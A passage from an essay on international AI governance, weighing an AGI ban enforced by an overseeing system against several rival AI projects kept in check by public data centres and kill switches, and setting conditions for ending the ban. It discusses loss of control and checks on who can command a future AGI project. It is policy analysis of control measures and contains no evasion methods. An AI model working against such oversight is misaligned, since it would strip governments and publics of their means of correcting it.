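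*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that a process involving more people and institutions is harder to coordinate, but argues that it may be more practical than a single act and involve less extreme risk-taking. For dangers that develop over years, such as mirror life, this slower process is probably good enough. It is less suitable for an attack that could happen tomorrow, so national police and health agencies would still need the authority to act without waiting for an international vote.

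A small addition to the enforcer's order, a duty to report certain dangers it found by chance while looking for rival AGI, would make these institutions more effective. If the enforcer came across a mirror-life laboratory, it would tell the biological inspectorate. If it learned that criminals were inside a hospital's network, it would warn the hospital. It would not search for these dangers or act against them itself. The drafters would need to keep the list of reportable dangers short and public, or the duty could become an excuse for general surveillance. They would also have to decide what to do when a report would reveal a software flaw that the enforcer wanted to exploit. The order should normally favour disclosure, since the enforcer should rarely need such a flaw and hospitals always need protection.

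A different way to divide power is to allow several strong AI projects. *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, proposes letting companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. Data centres that develop frontier AI would make their activity public. If the deal collapsed, new computing power could be destroyed, for example with kill switches controlled by the rival. This approach does more to prevent one group from ruling everyone than any duty added to the mandate would. But it also leaves more advanced AI in the world, with more chances for someone to lose control of it or misuse it.

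### Conditions for ending the ban

The agreement can also address the other harms through its conditions for ending the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that the ban might end only after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agreed on which methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and proliferation could be another condition. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, power concentration and the risk of war between great powers.

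This is a better test than Goertzel's 200 years because it depends on whether people are ready. It would also give governments a reason to use the time well. A country that wanted AGI's benefits would first have to help make DNA screening universal or secure its power grid, even if it cared little about either. The ban itself could stay narrow, and the inspectors who checked AI chips would need no authority over prisons or virus research.

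Conditions for ending a ban, however, do not protect people while it is in force. A country could suffer an epidemic in the tenth year of a ban that required biological safeguards by the thirtieth. The agreement would also need earlier deadlines. For example, it could require every signatory to make DNA screening compulsory within three years. Members would not want to expel a country for missing a deadline, because they could then no longer monitor its chips. The penalty should therefore be milder, such as less access to shared computing facilities.

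Strict conditions for lifting the ban could also make it permanent. A ban that lasts until misuse is eliminated, for example, would never end. Scher and colleagues recognise that the agreement may fail before its conditions are met, and that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the ban and building superintelligence themselves. The standards therefore have to be achievable. Inspectors can measure what share of DNA suppliers check their orders, or how long hospitals take to install critical updates, and compare the results with a target.

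Power concentration is much harder to measure, and the governments that judged it would often be judging themselves. A useful condition would apply to the AGI project that follows the ban. Before the project started, independent engineers could verify that no single government or company could give it secret orders, and its controllers could prove in a rehearsal that they could hand it over to their successors. Countries outside the project should have a vote on whether it had passed, since they would have the least protection if it failed.
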